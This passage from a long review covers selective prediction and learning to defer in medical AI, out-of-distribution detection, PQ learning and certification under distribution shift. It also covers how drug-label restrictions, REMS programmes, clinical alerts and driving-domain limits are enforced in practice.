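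In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) change the abstention rule but not the model. Their method, IFAC, is for tasks such as predicting whether someone has a high income. It first searches past predictions for patterns that may be discriminatory. In their example, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of others with that degree. When a new case fits such a pattern, IFAC compares the prediction with the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group, such as white men.

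If a prediction looks fair, IFAC keeps it when the model is confident and declines the case when it isn't. If a prediction looks unfair but the model is confident, IFAC sends the case to a person and explains why the prediction looks unfair. Lenders and colleagues report that, among the cases the model answers, error rates and the share of favourable decisions then differ less between demographic groups.

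If a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, IFAC reverses it. It also reverses some suspicious predictions when declining them all would push coverage below the developer's minimum. Reversing predictions is hard to defend in medicine. An uncertain diagnosis should go to a clinician, and changing "healthy" to "ill" because the comparison looks unfair does not make the new diagnosis correct.

Equal accuracy among the answered cases also leaves out the people who get no answer. In the coeliac disease study, ill children were disproportionately likely to get no answer. Whether that is fair to them depends on how long they wait and how good the pathologist is.

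### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed penalty, which assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) drop this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and call their method *learning to defer*. Their example is a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. The paper proves that learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention when the human's expected error is the same for every case.

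Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors cost the same and a review is free. The system should defer when

probability of the model's top class ≤ probability that the human is right about this case

A model with 70% confidence in its answer should give it if the human is right about such cases 60% of the time, and defer if the human is right 80% of the time.

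Reviewer errors can greatly change the range for deferral when misses and false alarms have unequal costs. In the earlier example, the system deferred when the probability of disease was between 1% and 50%. Now suppose the reviewer misses 10% of diseased patients and never raises a false alarm. A review then costs 0.5 plus 10% of 50*p*, or 0.5 + 5*p*. The limit for clearing a patient barely changes, from 1% to 1.1%, but the limit for flagging one falls from 50% to 8.3%, so review is no longer the best choice for most of the original range. At a disease probability of 20%, for example, flagging costs 0.8 and a review costs 1.5.

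A developer could train the model first, estimate the human's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the model's limited capacity on cases the human already handles well. In their example, the human is perfect on the larger of two groups, and a simple model trained on everyone ends up separating the classes in neither. The better plan is to train it for the smaller group and defer on the rest. They therefore train both parts together, by giving the network one extra output that means "defer". For a case with true class *y*, the quantity to minimise is

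−log *q*(*y*) − *h* · log *q*(defer)

where *q* is the share of the network's total score that goes to each output, and *h* is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training thus always pushes the network towards the true class, and also towards deferring if the human was right.

To set the rule, the developer needs a record of human decisions on cases with a known outcome. Madras and colleagues suggest that these decisions could come from many people instead of the doctor who will take the deferred cases. That makes the data easier to collect, but a rule fitted to the average radiologist may work poorly for a trainee.

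Researchers have extended the method to choose among several experts, work that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty. For fluid around the lung, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the ordinary method, at the same F1 score, which combines the share of ill patients a system finds with the share of its positive results that are correct.

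### A test on breast screening records

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial product, so they can't train it together with the rule for deferring. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC that needs only the product's confidence score. CoDoC uses past cases with a known diagnosis to estimate whether the clinicians or the AI did better at each score, and it defers to clinicians at the scores where they did better. Only 243 of the 12,169 cases used to fit CoDoC for UK breast screening were cancers. With so few cancers, many different thresholds fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates before setting the thresholds.

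They tested it on records from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months of the scan. In the UK, two readers examine each scan, and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
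| CoDoC, set for more detected cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting for fewer false alarms, CoDoC caught about as many cancers as the readers, and false alarms fell from roughly 990 to 790, or about 20%, although the abstract gives 25%. With the setting for more detected cancers, it found about 14 more than the readers did but also raised about 250 more false alarms. The AI alone did worse than the readers on both measures, so the gain came from letting each handle the cases it was better at.

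Deferring cases based on the model's confidence score doesn't always help. For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial products. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results with the other two. A hospital should therefore use its own records to check whether its staff and software make mistakes at different scores before it pays for a deferral system.

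The researchers ran CoDoC on old records, so it did not affect anyone's care. Google DeepMind (2023), whose staff helped develop it, described the settings as hypothetical. In live use, readers would see only the deferred scans and would know that these were difficult for the software. They might read them more carefully than the original readers did, or tire sooner. A later system for grading liver scarring uses the same approach. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the model was better at diagnosing early disease, and combining them reduced radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

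### Abstention as a pretext

Every rule in this section assumes that the organisation wants someone to decide the cases the model declines. A lender that would rather not serve certain applicants could set a higher confidence threshold for them, or train its model to report low confidence on them, and then leave their files unread without ever having to refuse them. Its published error rate would look excellent, because selective risk excludes everyone who gets no answer.

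A regulator could make this harder by requiring lenders to report, for each group, how many cases the system declines, how long those applicants wait and what the reviewers decide. If reviewers approve nearly all the declined cases from one group, the threshold for that group is probably too high. A deadline for a human decision on every declined case would also stop lenders from refusing applicants by never answering them.

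An auditor can also test the confidence scores by running the model on cases with known outcomes. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy for everyone except one group, for which it is right 95% of the time at 60% confidence, the lender needs to explain the mismatch. The cause may be innocent, such as a shortage of training data, but the lender should still correct the scores. The auditor also needs proof that the model being tested is the one used on real applications.

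## Detecting cases from outside the tested domain

An abstention threshold protects patients only if the model is less confident about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model judges moles by width alone. The moles in its training data were up to 9 mm wide, and most of those wider than 5 mm were malignant. The model's log-odds of malignancy are 0 at 5 mm and rise by 1 with each additional millimetre, so it gives a 6 mm mole a 73% chance of being malignant. The same formula gives a harmless birthmark 15 mm wide a 99.995% chance, which makes the model more confident about the birthmark than about any mole in its training data.

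The birthmark is a novel case, while a 5 mm mole is an ambiguous one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the remedies *novelty rejection* and *ambiguity rejection*. Researchers call novel cases *out-of-distribution*.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how unreliable a model's confidence can be on unfamiliar material, using small language models that pick an answer from a list. The smallest model was right 73% of the time on familiar tasks but only 18% of the time when it sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On that task and a set of financial news, 30% to 60% of its decisions were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about, so no usable confidence threshold would have made it safe on either.

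### How the detectors decide

The simplest detector reuses the confidence score and flags a case as unfamiliar when the top probability is low. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) warns that this can flag cases that are merely ambiguous. In the mole example, it would decline the 5 mm moles and accept the birthmark.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks, often five, that a developer trains on the same task from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks to agree on familiar cases but not on unfamiliar ones, so the system declines a case when their answers diverge. The networks can still agree on a wrong answer, because they can learn the same misleading patterns from the same data.

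Distance detectors use a network's *features*, the numbers it computes from an image just before it answers. *Position* (2026) describes a popular version based on the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a case lies from the average of a class, relative to the spread of that class:

distance² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here *z* is the new case's features, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the features vary together. Take two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A case that is 5 units from the average on both has a squared distance of 25 + 0.25, so almost all of the distance comes from the first feature. The system declines any case that is too far from every class.

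Saeed and colleagues measured each input's distance to the nearest stored examples and called the input unknown if it was farther away than 95% of familiar inputs. This cut-off therefore flags about 5% of ordinary cases. If one scan in 1,000 comes from outside the domain and the detector catches it, a clinic must review about 51 flagged scans to find it.

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training data, and the system declines improbable ones. But a blank image can get a high probability because plain images are easy to predict. A *likelihood ratio* corrects for this by dividing the input's probability under the model of tested cases by its probability under a second, more general model. Both models give the blank image a high probability, so its plainness doesn't raise the ratio. The result depends on how well the developer chose the second model.

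Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither uncertainty nor distance in feature space is the same as unfamiliarity. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate them, so a fox with doglike ears may look like an ordinary dog. The researchers found that larger models, more data and training on known outliers did not remove this mismatch, and that density models have their own limits.

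### Easy outliers and hard ones

Published detection rates depend heavily on how much the outliers differ from valid inputs. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in distinguishing 50 brain scans from 50 outliers, which included X-rays and non-medical pictures. The detector caught all the outliers and wrongly rejected one brain scan. The test did not include brain CTs or damaged MRI slices, which a hospital is more likely to send by mistake than non-medical pictures.

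A simple method may be enough to filter out images that are not retinal photographs. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that telling the two apart may be fairly easy, because clinics take retinal photographs under standard conditions. Such a filter would not catch a retinal photograph from an untested camera.

A detector can also correctly identify unfamiliar cases and still be poor at predicting errors. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), a distance detector was too cautious in almost all the experiments and did not reliably catch poor segmentations of familiar scans. The paper recommends combining it with an uncertainty score. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound,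 likewise found that good detection and trustworthy classification do not always go together.

Saeed and colleagues tested distance as a predictor of errors on its own. It scored 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models found some unfamiliar tasks easy, and they gave confident wrong answers to some general-knowledge questions that resembled familiar material. When the researchers removed the correct option, leaving only wrong answers, their full system still answered about 60% of the questions.

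### Why no model can be right everywhere

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, explain why better training alone cannot solve the problem. Far from the training data, many rules that fit the data equally well give different answers, and nothing in the data shows which rule is right. Even close to the training data, a single error can make a model wrong on most new cases, because those cases may mostly be copies of the one it misclassifies. For example, a spammer who finds one picture that gets past a filter can send it a million times.

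Their solution is to let the system abstain and to show it a batch of the new cases, without labels, before it decides which ones to answer. They call this *PQ learning*, where *P* is the population behind the training data and *Q* is the new one. For any *P* and *Q*, the learner must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

rejection rate on *P* + error rate on *Q* ≤ ε

The limit on how many cases the system rejects applies only to familiar cases, because no limit is possible for new ones. If the new cases have nothing in common with the familiar ones, the system may have to decline all of them.

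The error rate in this formula is the share of all new cases that the system answers wrongly, whereas selective risk is the share of wrong answers among only the cases it answers. If the formula's error rate is 2% and the system answers only 10% of the new cases, a fifth of its answers could be wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases.
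2. Look for a rival of the same type that agrees with it on all the training cases but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new ones.
3. Decline every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining cases until no such rival exists.

The algorithm works because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier still made many errors on the remaining cases, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

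With *n* labelled training cases and *n* unlabelled new ones, Rejectron keeps the rejection rate on *P* below ε\* and the error rate on *Q* below 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

The *VC dimension*, *d*, measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of cases that such classifiers can label in every possible way, and equals 10 for a linear rule with nine measurements. For that rule, with a δ of 5% and 100,000 cases of each sort, the formula guarantees only an error rate below 20% and a rejection rate below 10%. With 10 million cases of each sort, the limits fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. The formula gives no useful guarantee for a modern neural network, which is far more flexible.

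The guarantee also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both populations, that some classifier of the chosen type is always right, and that the developer can find the classifier that fits best. If even the best classifier may be wrong in 2% of cases in each population, no method can guarantee that both rates stay below 5%.

A clinic that examines patients one at a time can't check a batch of new cases beforehand, but it could check that day's cases each evening. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spotting a cluster of odd lung scans early in the Covid pandemic would have been valuable even after the fact.

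Researchers tested a simplified version of this method on handwriting. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then added capitals or thousands of near-copies of a few misread letters to the test batch. A second classifier learned to distinguish training cases from test cases, and the system declined to classify anything that looked distinctly new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. *SelectiveNet*, an abstaining network trained without the test batch, handled the capitals well but failed on the repeated misreadings.

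Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to excuse unrepresentative data. If a face classifier fails on dark-skinned people because it was trained on light-skinned ones, they would rather its developers collect better data, or in some cases not use machine learning at all, than have the system turn those people away.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the method to systems that take a series of actions. The system copies an expert and stops as soon as its chosen policy disagrees with any of a small set of other policies that fit the training data equally well. A car trained on dry roads could pull over in a blizzard before its first bad turn. But the developer must already have recordings of an expert driving in such conditions, though they don't need to include the steering commands.

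### Accepting or rejecting a whole population

A hospital that is about to install a product may want one answer for all its patients. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that sees labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from the new population. It either rejects that population or accepts it and supplies a classifier. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

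- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate in the new population is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

One way to decide whether to accept a new population is to compare its moments, which include averages, spreads and correlations, with those of the training data. If enough of them match, a polynomial that fits the training data well will also fit the new population. Another way is to find the region where the training data don't determine the right answer, and reject the population if too many new cases fall there.

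Klivans and colleagues assume nothing about how the new inputs are distributed, but their efficient methods require strong assumptions about the training inputs, for example that they follow a bell curve. The classifiers must also be simple, such as linear rules or small decision trees. For some other types of classifier, they proved that any such test takes time that grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If no single rule is right in both populations, the guarantee weakens by an amount that no method can avoid.

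Medical scans and neural networks don't meet these conditions, so a hospital can't get such a certificate today. Even if it could, completeness protects a population from rejection only if it matches the training data. The test might reject a hospital whose patients differ from that data, even if the model would work well for them.

### How far real abstention falls short

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that answers every case the model gets right before any it gets wrong. If the model is right in a share *a* of all cases and answers a share *c*, the ideal accuracy is

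1 if *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* if *c* > *a*

The model in the ten-case example from the discussion of thresholds was right on seven cases. At 70% coverage, an ideal ranking would have kept those seven, for an accuracy of 100%. The model's ranking kept six of them and one wrong answer, for an accuracy of 86%, which is 14 percentage points lower.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

| Source | What goes wrong | What can help |
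| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | The input does not settle the answer | Several expert labels per case, to measure the noise |
| Limited model | The model is too simple for the task | A larger model |
| Ranking | Some wrong answers get more confidence than right ones | An ensemble, or a second model that predicts errors |
| Small samples | Chance affects the threshold and the measured accuracy | More validation cases |
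| Training and shift | Training stops short of the best fit, or the cases change | Better training, adaptation to the new cases |

The paper presents a formula in which the gap can't exceed the sum of these terms, but the formula fails in some cases. For example, suppose each patient has a 30% chance of being ill and a model calls everyone ill. At 30% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the model's is 30%, a gap of 70 points, but the paper's terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 30 points. The list is still a good guide to what a developer should check.

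The experiments on ranking are more useful than the formula. Developers often calibrate a model so that answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If calibration keeps the cases in the same order, for example by lowering one from 76% to 65% and another from 70% to 60%, the system still answers the same cases for any given share of cases answered. On a set of images in 100 classes, a standard calibration method made the probabilities more accurate but barely changed the gap. Averaging five networks, which can reorder the cases, shrank the gap the most.

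Noise set a harder limit. For a 4-billion-parameter language model on a broad exam, the gap averaged 10.7 points across all coverage levels, ranging from 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions to 31.6 on the noisiest.

To study shift, Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photographs with blur, fog and other effects. They also used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The gap grew as the corruption became more severe, and the same problem appeared in the cancer images from the new hospital system. The models became confidently wrong, and declining their least confident cases no longer left the easy ones. One change of hospital system isn't enough to estimate how large the effect usually is, but buyers of medical products face the same kind of change.

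### What shift does to a certificate

Priye and colleagues tested their precision certificates under changing traffic, using requests to a conversational assistant. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the assistant's categories. The target was 90% precision, but when out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%.

If a developer knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can reweight the old calibration data. Suppose that out-of-scope cases made up 6.25% of that data but now make up 30% of the traffic. Each out-of-scope case should then count 4.8 times as much, and every other case about three-quarters as much. The developer then certifies new thresholds on the reweighted data.

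| Method at 30% out of scope | Precision | Coverage | Wrong answers per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighting with the exact mix | 93.5% | 45.5% | about 30 |
| Reweighting with an estimated mix | 86.7% | 68.7% | about 91 |

Reweighting with the exact mix restored the guarantee, but the assistant answered fewer than half of all requests. Developers normally have to estimate the mix, and in this case reweighting with the estimate left precision below the target.

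Reweighting works only when the mix of cases has changed. It can't help if the same inputs start to have different outcomes, as when a hospital adopts a new treatment and patients who used to deteriorate now recover. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident, correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels restored precision to 91.3% but left coverage at 51.7%. At 10%, they could not certify any threshold, so the system declined every case.

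Monitoring was too slow to prevent harm, because the system would give many people wrong answers before an alarm was likely. With a 2.5% change, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. It checked the true answer for 5% of the traffic, so 2,000 requests would yield 100 checked cases, containing only two or three extra errors.

To detect changes in class frequency, Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of predicted answers in each run of 50 decisions with the usual mix. This caught 95% to 99% of the changes that detectors based on confidence or distance had missed. A clinic could use the same test to notice that its software has started flagging twice as many patients, but the test would not show whether the cause is an outbreak or a faulty camera.

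### When a plain rule is safer

A clinic usually knows a patient's age, the camera model and the language of a document before the model runs. If nobody has tested the system on children, a date-of-birth check will exclude nearly all of them. A detector that works from the image would have to infer age, and the image may show little sign of it. Testing the detector would be fairly easy because it requires scans of children but no diagnoses. If it flagged all 59 scans in a test, that would show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of children, though it could still miss up to one in twenty.

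Explicit rules miss problems that nobody has named. An approved camera can have a dirty lens or new image-processing software. A lung-scan model from 2019 could not have listed Covid as an exclusion, and Covid patients would have met every condition on its label. The hidden groups that Bissoto and colleagues found in chest X-rays had similar records but very different error rates. Problems like these can justify using a detector despite its false alarms.

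Rules also fail when the record is wrong. If a form is set to English but the patient writes in Spanish, a simple language detector is more reliable than the setting. It makes sense to apply the written exclusions first, then check whether the input looks unfamiliar, and then apply the confidence threshold, because a high confidence score means little for a case that should have failed an earlier check.

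None of these checks can detect that the right answer has changed for inputs that look the same. If the hospital knows about such a change in advance, for instance because it is about to adopt a new referral guideline, it should suspend the model on the day the guideline takes effect and retest it, since a monitor would raise an alarm only after the model had given a number of wrong answers.

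## Making the exclusions hold in use

A line on a label or a date-of-birth check protects patients only if it changes what people do. Researchers have measured this most closely for drugs. The label for the heartburn drug cisapride, for example, carried a clear warning that many doctors did not follow.

### A warning that changed little

Cisapride went on sale in the United States in 1993 and could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances. Some patients were at risk because of another illness or a second medicine. *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary from the US government health-research agency AHRQ, gives the antibiotic erythromycin as an example of such a medicine. In June 1998 the FDA declared cisapride contraindicated in all these patients and strengthened the boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals.

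*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before this action with the year after, using records of more than 22,000 users in each period. The share of users with a contraindication fell from 26% to 24% at one health insurer, from 30% to 28% at another, and from 60% to 58% in a state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The reductions were also minor among new users, so doctors leaving existing patients on a drug that had caused them no trouble does not fully explain the small change.

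*Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications* (Guo, Curkendall and colleagues, 2003) reports a more encouraging result. The study followed 38,757 patients from July 1993 to December 1998 and measured how often a pharmacy dispensed cisapride while the patient had a supply of a contraindicated drug. This happened in 3.6% of dispensings overall. The rate fell by about one percentage point after the June 1998 warning (p = 0.045), but two earlier label changes had no significant effect.

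Both findings can be right, because Smalley and colleagues counted patients with any contraindication, including diseases, while Guo and colleagues counted only dispensings that overlapped with a contraindicated drug. Suppose 100 patients each collect cisapride ten times a year. Twenty have heart disease, and ten others take one short course of erythromycin that overlaps with a single dispensing. Then 30% of patients have a contraindication, but only 1% of dispensings overlap with a contraindicated drug. If pharmacists prevent half of those overlaps, the share of dispensings falls by half, to 0.5%, while the share of patients falls only to 25%.

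The difference also suggests that a warning works better when the person receiving it can check whether it applies. A pharmacist's computer usually lists a patient's other medicines but not her heart disease, so the pharmacist can act on a letter about erythromycin but can do much less with one about heart failure.

By the end of 1999 there had been 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms with cisapride, including 80 deaths, according to the FDA (2000). The manufacturer, Janssen (2000), said that about 85% of the cases involved patients with known risk factors, so perfect compliance with the label might have prevented about 290 of the 341 cases. Janssen ended general sales in July 2000 and kept supplying only patients who met the criteria of a limited-access programme. Many people who could have taken the drug fairly safely lost easy access to it, largely because doctors kept prescribing it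 to patients with known risk factors.

### Making the pharmacy check

US law now lets the FDA require a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy* (REMS) for a dangerous drug. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* describes the stronger tools, which include patient registries, certification of doctors and pharmacies, and proof of a blood test before a pharmacy dispenses the drug. In May 2023, 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS, and 59 of them used at least one of these tools.

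The programme for isotretinoin, called iPLEDGE, is among the strictest. Isotretinoin treats severe acne and can cause severe birth defects. Charrow, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex*, describe how it worked for patients who could become pregnant:

1. The doctor, the patient and the pharmacy register in a central database.
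2. The patient uses two forms of contraception, starting a month before treatment.
3. Every month she has a pregnancy test. Within seven days of it, the doctor confirms the negative result and she confirms her contraception.
4. The pharmacy dispenses a month's supply only if the database shows that every step is complete.

iPLEDGE is a much stronger control than a label, but its measured benefit is small and uncertain. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) compared it with the programme it replaced, among 8,344 patients in California. Pregnancies exposed to the drug fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment. With only 29 such pregnancies in the study, the confidence interval ran from a 64% lower risk to a 61% higher one. The older programme had safeguards too, so the study can't show how iPLEDGE compares with a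 label alone. Pregnancies continued under iPLEDGE, and *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* puts the number reported between 2006 and 2017 at more than 4,600.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Charrow and colleagues reviewed 418 patients at two Boston hospitals. Treatment started late for 38, and the recorded reasons included trouble with the iPLEDGE website (11 patients), missed appointments or tests (7) and missed collection windows (6). Another 35 had their treatment interrupted, which happened to 12.0% of non-white patients and 4.8% of white patients. Non-white patients also stopped early more often (43.5% against 30.1%), but iPLEDGE probably explains little of that gap directly. Most people who stopped early disappeared from the records, and staff attributed only two of 154 cases to a missed collection window. The study also had no comparison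 group of patients outside iPLEDGE.

A central database can also be wrong or unavailable. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (Cyrulnik, Gewirtzman and colleagues, 2016) compared the registry with 357 medical charts and found full agreement in only 73.1%. In most of the mismatches, the chart recorded a prescription that was missing from the registry. In December 2021 the programme moved to a new platform, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. The manufacturers were still restoring accounts a month later, according to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* page. Patients who had met every safety condition went without their medicine because the software could not confirm that they had met them.

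The FDA approved looser rules in February 2026, to take effect 180 days later. Doctors can let patients take pregnancy tests at home during and after treatment, but tests before treatment must still be done in a medical setting. A patient who misses the seven-day collection window no longer has to wait before repeating the test. Doctors who accept home tests must have a procedure to limit misread and falsified results. The rules therefore require the strictest check before the first dose, when it prevents the most harm, and allow weaker evidence afterwards.

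A restriction can also enforce one exclusion and fail to enforce another. Fast-acting fentanyl products are approved only for cancer patients who already tolerate opioids. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) compared prescriptions under Medicare, the US insurance mainly for older people, before and after enrolment in the risk programme became compulsory in March 2012. Before then, 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share dropped immediately by about six percentage points and continued to fall. But most prescriptions went to patients without cancer, and their share did not change significantly in the main analysis. Doctors may have thought it dangerous to prescribe to patients without opioid tolerance but considered the cancer requirement a technicality.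 Total prescribing fell by 27% and began to rise again about a year later.

Restrictions can also outlive their purpose. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other medicines have not helped, can destroy white blood cells. The FDA (2025) ended its safety programme for the drug, known as a REMS, in June 2025 because it concluded that doctors now understood the danger and that the label was enough. It still recommends blood tests, but pharmacies no longer have to see the results. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, report that new prescriptions rose from 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 person-months. But the number of new patients fell from 154 to 140 a month, and the rate rose because the database contained far fewer people at risk in the later period. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the programme had been keeping patients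 from treatment.

### Turning the rules into software

An AI product can carry out most of these checks itself every time someone uses it, whereas a pharmacy sees a patient once a month.

| Measure | How it works | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required eligibility field | Staff answer a question, such as whether the patient is pregnant, before the software runs | A few seconds for every patient | Staff guess, or give the answer that produces a result |
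| Age and device check | The software reads the date of birth and camera model from the record or image file | A link to the clinic's records, and an update for each new camera | Data are missing, wrong or lost when another program converts the file |
| Hard stop | The software gives no result if an exclusion applies | Delays for patients with a good reason for an exception | Staff change an entry to get past it, or use another tool |
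| Site licence | The software runs only at clinics whose staff, equipment and referral route the maker has checked | Inspections, and no service at clinics that can't afford them | Trained staff leave or the clinic replaces its equipment |
| Location limit | The software runs only on approved roads, wards or networks | Maps and lists that someone must keep current | The location is right but conditions there have changed |
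| Safe handover | The system passes the case to a named person with enough time to act | Someone has to be available | Nobody responds, or too many cases arrive together |

The developer also has to decide what happens when a field is blank. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients who otherwise look eligible, 20 of them are pregnant, and the pregnancy field is blank in a random tenth of all records. If the software treats a blank as "no", it will examine about two pregnant patients by mistake. If it treats a blank as "yes", it will turn away those two and about 98 others. Asking staff to fill in the field avoids both problems but means about 100 short interruptions, so it is usually the best choice when somebody is present to answer.

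A required field gives staff a reason to enter something false, especially at the end of a busy day. The software can't verify the answers, but it can record every change. If a clinic often enters "pregnant", gets no result and changes the entry to "not pregnant" within a minute, someone should review those cases, though some will be honest corrections. It is safer to take the answer from an independent source, such as a laboratory record, where one exists.

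Site licences work best when they are narrow. The eye-screening label discussed earlier allows one camera model. A licence tied to the serial number of the clinic's camera would lapse when the clinic bought another, while one tied only to the clinic's name would stay valid even if the camera, staff and patients changed.

### Alerts and hard stops

The mildest form of enforcement is an alert that the user can dismiss. Hospitals have used these for years in drug-ordering software, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites dismissal rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that one large US health system generated 53,106 interruptive alerts a month for hospital inpatients, which took up about 71 hours of staff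 time. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is too little time to reconsider a treatment, so staff were probably dismissing most of these alerts by reflex.

Hard stops change behaviour more than alerts do, but they can also do harm. A randomised trial at two Philadelphia medical centres assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the usual drug-ordering system or one that almost completely blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of the alerts in the usual system. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. Strom, who led the trial, says in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that such blocks "should be used extremely judiciously", and gives prescribing isotretinoin to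 a pregnant patient as an example of when one is justified.

The same reasoning supports distinguishing contraindications from missing evidence on a label. A hard stop suits an exclusion with no sensible exceptions, or one where a safer alternative is immediately available, like the pacemaker exclusion on the specimen label for chest pain. For an untested group with no good alternative, a developer could require a second clinician to approve the use and record the reason. These records would also provide some of the missing evidence.

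### Operational design domains for cars

Car makers have had to build written limits into their products more completely than most medical developers have. An *operational design domain* is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE International, also covers the time of day and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic.

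California's 2022 permit for Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, shows how specific a domain can be. Cruise could charge for driverless rides only on certain streets in San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or heavy fog. A car can check these conditions with a map, a clock, a speedometer and its sensors, but eye-screening software has no similar way to check whether a patient is pregnant.

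Driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises, have not always had such limits. In May 2016 a Tesla using the Autopilot system hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, found that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In 2017 the board recommended that manufacturers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Florida in March 2019, and the board listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot among the causes.

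Tesla answered that such limits don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system. This resembles the argument for off-label prescribing, but a driver is much less able than a doctor to judge whether a use is safe. A doctor can read studies of an off-label use before choosing it, while a driver learns about Autopilot mostly from trips on which nothing went wrong. Those trips make it seem safer on unsuitable roads than it is.

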